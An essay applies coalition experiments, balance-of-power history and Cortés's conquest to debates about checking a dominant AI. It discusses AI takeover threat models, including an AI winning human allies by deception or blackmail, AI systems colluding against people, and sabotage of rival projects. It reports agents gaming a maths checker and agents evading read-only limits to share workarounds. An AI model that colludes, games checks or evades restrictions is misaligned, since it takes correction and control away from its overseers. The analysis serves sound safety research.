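In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory to predict which two members of a group of three will form a coalition. He assumed that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger person controls a weaker one, and that partners add their strengths together. A pair that is stronger than the third person controls that person, and within the pair the stronger partner controls the weaker one.

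Suppose Alice has a strength of 4, Bob 3 and Carol 2, so any two of them together are stronger than the third. Alice would control both of the others whichever partner she chose. Bob would control both if he joined Carol, but only Carol if he joined Alice, so he prefers Carol. Carol would control one person either way, so she has no preference. Caplow's theory therefore predicts that Carol will ally with Alice or Bob, and that Alice and Bob will not ally with each other.

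William Gamson added a rule for dividing the prize in 1961. He assumed that partners expect shares in proportion to the strength they bring.

| Pair | Alice's share | Bob's share | Carol's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 57% | 43% | – |
| Alice and Carol | 67% | – | 33% |
| Bob and Carol | – | 60% | 40% |

Gamson's theory predicts that only Bob and Carol will ally, because each does best with the other. Alice's strength would entitle her to a larger share, leaving less for her partner. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, restates both theories in terms of the core, the set of outcomes that no group of players would abandon for another they could bring about themselves. When shares are proportional to strength, Bob and Carol's alliance is the only pair in the core.

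The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in 1957 with 30 groups of three students. The players raced counters along a board. After each roll of a die, every player moved the number rolled times their own strength, so the strongest was certain to win unless the others allied. Any two players could merge their strengths for the rest of the game if they agreed how to split the prize. Each group played each pattern of strengths three times, for a total of 90 games per pattern.

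| Strengths | Alliance that included the strongest | Alliance of the two weaker players | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 29 | 59 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 25 | 64 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 22 | 8 | 60 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 21 | 7 | 62 |

In the first two patterns, the two weaker players could win by allying, and they did so in 66% and 71% of games. Random pairing would have produced that alliance a third of the time. In the 4, 3, 2 games, the weakest player was in the winning pair 88% of the time and the strongest 32%. In the last two patterns, the strongest player could beat the other two combined, and most groups formed no alliance.

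### Did the players misjudge their strength?

When the strengths are 4, 3 and 2, any two players can beat the third, so the player with 4 has no more bargaining power than the player with 2 once everyone expects an alliance. Harold Kelley and John Arrowood made this objection in 1960. When they simplified the procedure and let groups play the same pattern repeatedly, the preference for the weaker pair shrank as players gained experience.

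Later results were just as mixed. David Kline, in a thesis at Michigan State University, found that some studies of this pattern reported the two weak players uniting and splitting the prize in proportion to their strengths, while others reported all three pairs forming equally often and splitting it equally. He suspected that extraneous features of the experiments, including the unequal status that came with holding the largest number, had caused these results.

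The rule for sharing the prize seems to matter a great deal. When one experiment required partners to divide it in proportion to their strengths, the two weaker players allied in almost every game. They did so significantly less often in the earlier experiments, where partners could bargain over the shares. This supports Gamson's reasoning, but also means that a strong player who is free to accept a smaller share can compete for partners. In another experiment, where groups of three competed for a place in a $50 raffle, players tended to prefer the stronger partner.

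Players may also need to learn whom to ally with. Preston had 40 groups of three each play 30 games of a race in which the players' strengths were 4, 3 and 2. Partners could break their alliances. Players who allied with the weaker of their two opponents scored higher than those who allied with the stronger. Preston had expected competitive people to prefer the strongest partner at first and to change their minds with experience. Partners broke their alliances in many games but kept them in most.

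### When all the weak players are needed

In an apex game, the strong player needs only one partner to win, and two players can form an alliance with a single conversation. The weak players can win without the strong one only if they all unite.

Suppose four weak players and one strong player compete for a prize of 100. If the weak players unite and share equally, each gets 25. The strong player can offer one of them 30 to defect and keep 70. With nine weak players, each would get about 11 from uniting, so an offer of 15 would be enough. The more weak players there are, the less the strong player has to offer one of them to defect.

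The sociologist Pamela Oliver tested a remedy in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game* (1980). Economists call it a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether each individual cooperates. If the four weak players could fine a defector 10, the strong player would have to offer more than 35 instead of more than 25 to win one over. The results confirmed her prediction that such incentives would make a united front of the weak more likely.

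In an experiment with groups of five master's students, communication among the weak players and social pressure lowered the strongest player's results. The students seldom took revenge. The psychologist Samuel Komorita suggested in 1974 that powerful players could easily keep their advantage if they controlled what the weaker ones knew and whom they could talk to.

All these players faced small stakes, and nobody could eliminate an opponent for good. They could also see exactly how strong everyone was.

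### What balance-of-power theory predicts for states

States face much the same choice as the weaker players in these games, but no experimenter enforces their agreements. In the best-known modern account of how they choose, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that balances of power will keep forming wherever states want to survive and no authority stands above them. A state that fears the strongest can arm itself or find allies. Defense Priorities (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, calls finding allies external balancing. Waltz argued that secondary states that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side because the stronger one threatens them.

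Waltz wrote, "In international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994). He was describing the usual result and did not claim that every state resists every time.

A state can side with the power it fears or against it. The small Sicilian city of Camarina faced this choice during the Peloponnesian War, when Athens attacked Syracuse, Camarina's larger neighbour. The American Interest's *Do states align with or against the power they fear the most?* (2017) retells the debate from the Greek historian Thucydides. Hermocrates of Syracuse warned that his city was close by and would punish Camarina if it won without Camarina's help. Euphemus of Athens agreed that Syracuse was the main threat, since it was large and near, but argued that Camarina should therefore side with Athens.

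Camarina at first told both Athens and Syracuse that it would help neither, and sent troops to Syracuse only after the Athenians had begun to lose. Earlier, it could have balanced against Syracuse, the nearer danger, by joining Athens, or bandwagoned by siding with Syracuse out of fear.

Camarina's hesitation also shows why it can be hard to say who "the strongest" is. Athens had the larger empire, but Syracuse could reach Camarina much more easily. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states balance against threats, which depend on distance and intentions as well as power.

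Buck-passing helped the worst shot in the three-way duel, but it can go badly for states. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped the others would bear most of the burden of stopping Germany. Germany had defeated France by the summer of 1940, and in 1941 it broke its pact with the Soviet Union and invaded.

Schweller argues that theorists paid too little attention to states that want to gain something. A state may join the stronger side for a share of the spoils, as Italy did when it declared war on France in June 1940, with the French army already collapsing. A state that expects to profit this way has no reason to hold back out of fear of domination.

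### Rising powers over two thousand years

William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and six co-authors tested the theory outside modern Europe in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They compared eight case studies of international systems, together covering more than 2,000 years, to see whether states had balanced against a rising power and whether each system had stayed balanced or fallen under one state's control. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth published the longer studies as a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007).

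They concluded that the cases do not fit any theory that international systems tend towards balance. Some systems stayed divided for centuries, and others came under a single dominant power. Waltz had written in 1993 that hegemony, meaning domination by one state, "leads to balance through all of the centuries we can contemplate."

Ancient China is the clearest counterexample. By the third century BC, seven main states remained, as many as there are powers in Diplomacy, and Qin was the strongest. The other six tried several times to unite against it, and in 247 BC an alliance of five drove Qin's army back. But they also fought one another, and in 284 BC Qin joined a coalition that crippled Qi, the only state of comparable strength.

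Qin followed a policy of befriending distant states while attacking its neighbours. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered all six rival states, one after another. Qi, the furthest away, stayed out while the other five fell, and then surrendered almost without fighting.

Assyria, a kingdom in what is now northern Iraq, met more resistance at first. In 853 BC, a coalition led by Damascus fought its king at Qarqar in Syria and checked his advance. About 120 years later, Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, whose king asked Assyria for help and paid tribute. The Assyrians captured Damascus in 732 BC with Judah on their side.

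Smaller states in the eastern Mediterranean helped bring in Rome, which eventually ruled them. Around 200 BC, Pergamon and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was closer and seemed more dangerous. Rome defeated Macedon, then the Seleucid kingdom in Asia, and by 146 BC it controlled Greece.

Wohlforth and his co-authors blame failures like these partly on buck-passing and on uncertainty about which state was the real threat. Rulers also struggled to copy the reforms that had made a rival strong, because those reforms threatened powerful groups at home. A conqueror's ability to govern and tax what it had taken often limited its expansion. A state that could turn conquered land into more soldiers, as Qin could, grew stronger with each victory, as players do in Diplomacy.

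### Armies and navies

Jack Levy and William Thompson defend a narrower version of the theory. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they trace alliances among the great powers over the past five centuries, treating Europe and the global maritime system as separate systems. For each, they identify the leading power, measure how concentrated power was, and examine how often the other great powers allied with or against the leader and how large those alliances were.

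European great powers often formed alliances against the leading land power, but much less often against the leading sea power. When naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with it more often than against it.

The leader also had to be strong enough to alarm other states. Levy and Thompson's *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) summarises their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers.

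Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do to other states. A large army can seize territory and replace a government. A navy can control trade routes but cannot easily occupy another great power. Sea powers such as the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today have mostly wanted access to markets. Weaker states may resent the terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more.

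A leading sea power can also offer allies protection against a dangerous neighbour, access to trade, or a place on the side likely to win. Britain was the leading naval power when it joined coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon, the strongest rulers on the continent. But the great powers did occasionally combine against a leader at sea. France, Spain and the Dutch fought Britain during the American War of Independence, and Britain lost the Thirteen Colonies.

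This would also explain why no coalition of great powers formed against the United States after the Cold War, which many scholars had seen as a puzzle for the theory. Other explanations are possible. A single superpower is so far ahead that the others would need a very large coalition to contain it, and moving first would be risky for any of them. They may also hinder it through diplomacy rather than a military alliance, which political scientists call soft balancing.

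Even within Europe, resistance to the strongest was often slow. After Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805, Bavaria and several other German states sided with him and gained territory. Austria and Prussia, which he had beaten, sent troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812. They turned against him in 1813, after that invasion had destroyed most of his army. Some historians and political scientists doubt that the Napoleonic Wars support balance-of-power theory at all, because states were as likely to try to stay out of the conflict or join the winner as to resist.

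### What counts as a success for balancing

Defenders of the theory can accept most of these facts but dispute how to count successes. Suppose ten rulers try to conquer a region over 600 years. Coalitions stop nine of them, and the tenth founds an empire that lasts 300 years. Balancing worked against 90% of the attempts, but one power dominated the region for half of the period.

Once a state conquers all its rivals, none are left to form a coalition, so the record of balancing ends. By 250 BC, China's seven states had fought for more than two centuries without any of them conquering the rest, and an observer then could have taken this as proof that balancing worked. Europe's unbroken record of failed conquests may partly reflect that nobody has succeeded there yet. European coalitions could also draw on states at the edge of the continent or beyond it. Russia and Britain were essential to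 Napoleon's defeat, and the United States joined the coalitions against Germany in both world wars.

Levy and Thompson mainly reply that the theory was never universal, and that its claims about balancing and the absence of lasting hegemony apply only to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems. If so, evidence from the sea doesn't count against the theory. But China's warring states were on land and fought to survive, so they seem to be a fair test, which the theory fails.

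Their threshold also leaves out the many years in which nobody resisted a weaker leader, because it includes only leaders who came close to dominating. Leaving those years out is reasonable, since a small lead may threaten no one. But a coalition that waits until the leader is nearly dominant may act too late, as Qin's neighbours did.

*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the balance of power and concludes that the strong versions of balance-of-power theory do not fit the evidence. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about the review, Nexon allows that a weak version might. This version keeps the pressures that Waltz described but drops his prediction that they will produce a balance, so states may well feel threatened by the strongest among them and still fail to stop it.

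### How Cortés recruited the Aztecs' enemies

In the conquest of Mexico, the local powers combined against the strongest state, and a small foreign force ended up ruling them all. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, led by Tenochtitlan, that collected tribute from much of central Mexico. Many of its subjects resented the tribute, and the independent state of Tlaxcala had been at war with the empire for decades.

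Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards, failed to destroy them, and then allied with them. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan that November and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and persuaded most of its men to join him.

That summer, the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could have destroyed them but instead renewed its alliance with them. Cortés then won over a faction in Texcoco, the second city of the Aztec alliance, which gave him a base on the lake around Tenochtitlan. He launched 13 small warships there and besieged the capital, which fell in August 1521.

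In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about artificial intelligence, used the history of the conquistadors to argue against the view that one group can take over only if it has more power than everyone else combined. Cortés never had nearly that much power of his own. According to Kokotajlo, native allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army, and after Tenochtitlan fell, Cortés used native troops against neighbouring states. Kokotajlo thought an AI system might take over in the same way, with modest advantages and by exploiting divisions among its opponents. He summarized the argument in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

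Kokotajlo's other cases are Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he predicted that further reading would lead him to conclude that steel armour had mattered most to Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave that exact order only a 20% chance of being right. He said in the talk that the histories he had read since had not changed his overall opinion.

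Some critics replied that disease decided the outcome in the Americas. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. But it killed people on both sides, including one of the Tlaxcalan leaders who had backed the alliance, so it is hard to say how much it helped Cortés. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. That shows Europeans could win without it, but Cortés might still have needed it.

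Another objection was that a conqueror has to leave troops behind to hold each new territory and can't easily turn the inhabitants into soldiers. The history supports Kokotajlo on this point, since all three commanders used local forces.

Historians have also questioned whether Cortés was in charge of the coalition at all. Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, and Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), give much of the credit to native rulers who used the Spaniards for their own purposes. For Tlaxcala, a few hundred foreigners with steel weapons were useful reinforcements in an old war. Much of the traditional story comes from Spaniards with reasons to distort it. Cortés, for example, had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and wrote to the king partly to justify himself. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in a student history journal, adds that Spanish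 accounts presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native people as childlike.

If the historians are right, the coalition resembled those in the three-player games, in which weaker players attack the strongest because it is the strongest. The Tlaxcalans had reason to think they could manage so few foreigners afterwards. But ships brought more men, horses and gunpowder from the Caribbean during the war, and settlers kept arriving after it. The Spanish crown granted Tlaxcala privileges for its help, but Tlaxcala became its subject. Tlaxcala's rulers had misjudged which partner would be stronger once the common enemy was gone. In the theory of self-enforcing coalitions, the danger of being left with a stronger partner stops players from joining.

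Cortés's success also doesn't show how often such a small force succeeds, because people remember him for succeeding. In 1517, Maya warriors drove off an earlier Spanish expedition to the same coast and fatally wounded its leader. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whose men had deserted to Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with horses and steel weapons. He found no powerful allies there, and only four of the men are known to have survived.

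## What this lends to arguments about rival AI systems

Some writers expect rivals to hold a dominant AI in check, much as weaker players can hold back a leader in Diplomacy. Others, including Kokotajlo with his history of the conquistadors, think a leading system could divide its rivals, win some of them over or outgrow them all. The argument for a balance of power has four steps:

1. Several companies or states have AI systems of similar strength.
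2. If one of them pulls ahead, the others notice and see it as a threat.
3. They act against it, together or separately.
4. They are strong enough to stop it, so nobody comes to dominate.

The outcome would be a multipolar world, with several comparable powers and no dominant one. The argument fails if someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all the others even if they combine. Something similar happens on a small scale in four-card Kuhn poker, where the player who acts last profits even against the best colluding pair.

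### Defence and sabotage

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, bases his version on defence. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which an AI system called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

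He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3 and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would then infect fewer than one, and the disease would die out.

Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter the leading AI, so his argument doesn't require its rivals to defeat it. The closest equivalent in the games is a stalemate line in Diplomacy, which a weaker side can hold against a stronger one. His defences depend on three conditions: the leading AI must not control everyone's local security forces, must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He also accepts that "defense is unrealistic precisely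 in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead."

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that such measures could prevent a sudden massacre but doubts that they would win a war. He gives the example of France, which would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies even if its power grid withstood every hack.

The other version relies on attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state would start by spying, then secretly tamper with a rival's training data or software. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or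 power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a leader could not easily protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

### Can rivals see the lead and keep up?

Cicero and Diplodocus played against people who didn't know which player was the program, so nobody could single them out. But everyone knows which companies make the leading AI models, which should make a leading company easier to gang up on than Cicero was.

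In 2025 the top developers also seemed to be close together. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 4 came out within three months of each other and all began to make progress on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

Rivals would also need to know what a company has not released and how fast it is improving. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also suggest letting AI systems inspect data centres and report only whether a site is building something destabilising, so that its other secrets stay private.

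Even a lead that everyone can see may grow too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. They argue that even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival six months behind would then trail by what used to be five years of progress.

Kokotajlo thinks the others probably could not resist a leader six months ahead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during such a speed-up. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, replies under his post that six months matters less if a takeover needs factories and machines that take years to build. They disagree mainly about how much an AI could do before it had those things. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin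 describes the worst case, in which one discovery puts its finder so far ahead that it makes every other possible improvement first.

Staying close to the leader is not enough if the rivals' systems can't be trusted either. Kokotajlo expects that making an AI reliably loyal to people would set a company back by more than three months. In that case, the companies near the front would be the ones that had skipped this work. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that defences tend to arrive late, and asks why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots.

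People may also fail to see the leading AI as a threat. In AI 2027, the company that built it and the American government both trust it. Similarly, the French players who left Diplodocus alone did so because they thought a German navy was harmless.

### Will anyone act?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think any single rival could disable an AI project through sabotage, so rivals wouldn't need to agree on a plan or trust each other. In Diplomacy, by contrast, several players usually have to cooperate to stop a leader with 17 centres.

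They may still pass the buck. Suppose stopping the leader is worth 100 to every rival, but costs 25 to whichever one does it, for example because the leader retaliates. A lone rival will act. If there are several, each would prefer that someone else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the rivals decide in the same way and can't agree on who should act, then in equilibrium each one acts just often enough to make acting and waiting equally good:

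chance that nobody acts = (*c* ÷ *b*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1))

Here *b* is the benefit to each rival, *c* is the cost of acting and *n* is the number of rivals, which must be at least two.

| Rivals able to stop the leader | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% |

In this example, adding rivals makes it less likely that anyone stops the leader. Sabotage is therefore a more credible threat between two superpowers than in a world with many capable states, unless the states agree in advance who will act. More rivals also make a false alarm more likely. If each of six states had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a project was dangerous, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did.

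There are also historical reasons for doubt. To show how far people will go when a rival is about to gain power, Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Coalitions stopped the rulers who came close to dominating Europe but failed to stop Qin.

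*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises three objections to relying on sabotage. Sabotage could escalate into war. If projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. And sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good. But the paper also argues that sabotage has an advantage, since a state that expects it has less reason to race.

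Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger of war, such as placing data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it would give states a reason to accept inspections, so that AI could eventually develop more safely.

### Can the leader recruit allies?

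A leader can also look for partners, as Cortés and Qin did, and the strongest player in an apex game needs only one.

A leading AI company or country would have a lot to offer potential members of a coalition against it. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes a future in which American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Both sides gain, and if several American companies compete for the work, the Germans might keep most of the profit. Germany would then have a good reason not to join a coalition against the United States.

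Such a leader would resemble the sea powers that Levy and Thompson studied, which seldom faced a coalition of great powers. The comparison would weaken if the leader also built robot armies that could invade its neighbours.

An AI that acted against its owners could look for human allies too. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists deception, blackmail and honest offers among the ways to win them over. An AI might promise people better treatment after it took charge. These allies could then rent servers and buy land in their own names, making the threat hard for the authorities to recognise.

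The people who accepted such an offer would run the risk that Tlaxcala ran with Cortés, of ending up subject to their partner.

### Would AI systems side with each other?

The balance-of-power argument usually treats each AI system as part of its owner's side. Karnofsky thinks a balance between companies or governments would not help if the systems had goals of their own and were willing to work together against people. In that case, the important comparison would be between the total number and resources of the AI systems and those of humanity.

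He estimates that whoever trained the first AI able to do a person's intellectual work could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He assumes the systems would cooperate and asks who would win.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI and nanotechnology, thinks people can design groups of AI systems so that collusion fails, even if nobody can trust any single system in the group. AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints this argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*.

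| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The others can carry on | The whole plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared history and aims | Different histories, opposing aims |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe |
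| Knowledge | All know the situation | Each knows only its own task |

Drexler proposes having some systems write plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people make the decisions. Suppose 20 systems check a harmful plan and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If all 20 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is only 10%. Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, doubts that real systems would be different enough. He notes that even if there were hundreds of leading companies, they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

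Cooperation between programs has varied a lot in experiments. The learning programs in Gifting needed contracts to form alliances, while most of the language models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted an offer to collude. The models in *Agent Island* favoured finalists made by the same company.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a larger test by Google DeepMind. The researchers gave 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 maths problems and told them not to cheat. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library of accepted solutions. After they had solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 accepted.

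| What the agents did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused, and warned or protested | 24% |
| Didn't know about it | 62% |

Copies of the same model therefore behaved very differently, and more of them objected than cheated. But the objections didn't stop the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and the agents had no way to remove a false solution. Drexler's scheme would need people to read the reports and act on them.

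His limits on communication have also proved hard to enforce. Clark describes researchers who found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to only read the internet, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. The agents on the wiki were working on the same kind of task for one company, so they are weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would combine.

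### Could people break up such a coalition?

Commenters on Kokotajlo's post disagree about what would happen if several companies' systems were all untrustworthy. Lukas Finnveden thinks the systems would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson replies that only one of them would need to inform on the others, and that people could reward it for doing so. People could also use courts and laws to make their promises more credible, whereas AI systems that planned to seize power by lying and breaking the law would have less reason to trust each other.

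An AI system deciding whether to join others against people faces a choice similar to the majority game, in which any two players can gain by combining against the third. Suppose three AI systems expect a 90% chance of success together and plan to split everything equally, so each can expect 30%. If people offer one of them 80% for its help, it does better by accepting as long as it thinks its chance of receiving that share is above 37.5% (0.30 ÷ 0.80).

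Finnveden doubts that people would make such a large offer. Davidson answers that a much smaller one might be enough if each additional resource is worth less to the AI than the last. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful.

Finnveden also points out that very capable systems might accuse each other, and people might not be able to tell which was telling the truth. Davidson thinks some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's computers. Players in the games could see who had attacked them, but people who relied on an AI informer would need some other way to check its claims.

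### Can one leader outgrow everyone else combined?

In Diplomacy, a leader can grow only by taking centres from other players or claiming those that are vacant at the start. But a country's economy can grow without taking anything from others, and Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others without attacking them.

If economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson expects advanced AI to change this, because countries could use their output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. He notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration. A simple version of the idea is

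*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of the world's output, the rest of the world trades as a single bloc with 40%, and *k* is 0.001.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
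| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

If the leader starts with 40% of world output and the others trade as one bloc, the bloc outgrows it. But if the others are split into three groups of 20% that don't trade with each other, the leader's share reaches 67% by year 20, because each group is smaller than the leader and grows more slowly. This is a coalition problem like the ones in the games, except that the members cooperate by trading rather than by fighting.

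A leader needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow a united opposition. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so he thinks a bloc of countries is more likely to outgrow the rest than a single country is.

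A leader that cut off trade would also have to learn to make everything it had been importing. The equipment for making computer chips, for example, comes from several countries. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this setback because rapid growth would soon make up for it.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. China and Japan caught up quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that others invented. To keep its lead, a country would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad and prevent spying, even though this would make it poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop copying, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

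A reply on the forum LessWrong to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* suggests that copying could become much harder if AI systems did all the sensitive work, because there would be no employees to leak secrets and nowhere for human spies to hide. The commenter thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. Davidson left military responses out of his analysis, so it doesn't test whether rivals would use the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect.

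Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would turn on each other. If 51 people out of 100 outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. In the theory of self-enforcing coalitions, members' fear of being turned on next can stop a coalition from forming. He thinks a shared ideology might overcome this fear, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could prevent a split.

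A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that was far ahead when collecting energy in space became possible might claim most of the rest.

For a single company, the task is much harder. Davidson imagines one that already has $1 trillion of machines and buildings and nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would have to double its machines and buildings every month to reach $512 trillion in time. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year, so he thought this was possible but unlikely. He later found it more plausible, because the company's AI might already be far more capable by then.

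### How the games differ from the world

Many of these disagreements are about conditions that the games held fixed.

| Feature | In the games | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Fixed or limited, such as 34 supply centres | Can grow, and people may open up new ones |
| Starting positions | Equal, or averaged out by rotating seats | Very unequal in money, chips and staff |
| Strength | Usually visible on the board | Partly secret |
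| Players | A fixed number, who can't merge or copy themselves | Companies can start up, merge or close, and AI systems can make copies |
| Rules | The same for everyone throughout | Governments can change them, and companies can lobby |
| Being ahead | Gives more pieces at most, never better skill | May speed up the research that creates the lead |

Some of these differences help the leader. If being ahead makes a developer better at AI research, rivals have less time to respond than they would in Diplomacy, where the leader gains a few units but doesn't get better at planning. Kokotajlo also expects the leading AI companies to absorb their competitors or drive them out of business, which would leave fewer players to form a coalition.

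Other differences help the rivals. AI companies often learn from each other's products, whereas players in most of the experiments could not copy the leader's skill. Governments can regulate a dominant company, split it up or take it over, but Cicero's opponents could not change the rules when they were losing. A country that fears being left behind can also start its own AI programme, while new players could not join the experiments partway through.

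Governments can also shape some of these conditions before anyone gains a large lead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties keep access to the most advanced AI. Buterin likewise wants countries to develop their own security technology and share AI capabilities widely. But wide sharing would also give these capabilities to terrorists, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep dangerous ones away from such groups.
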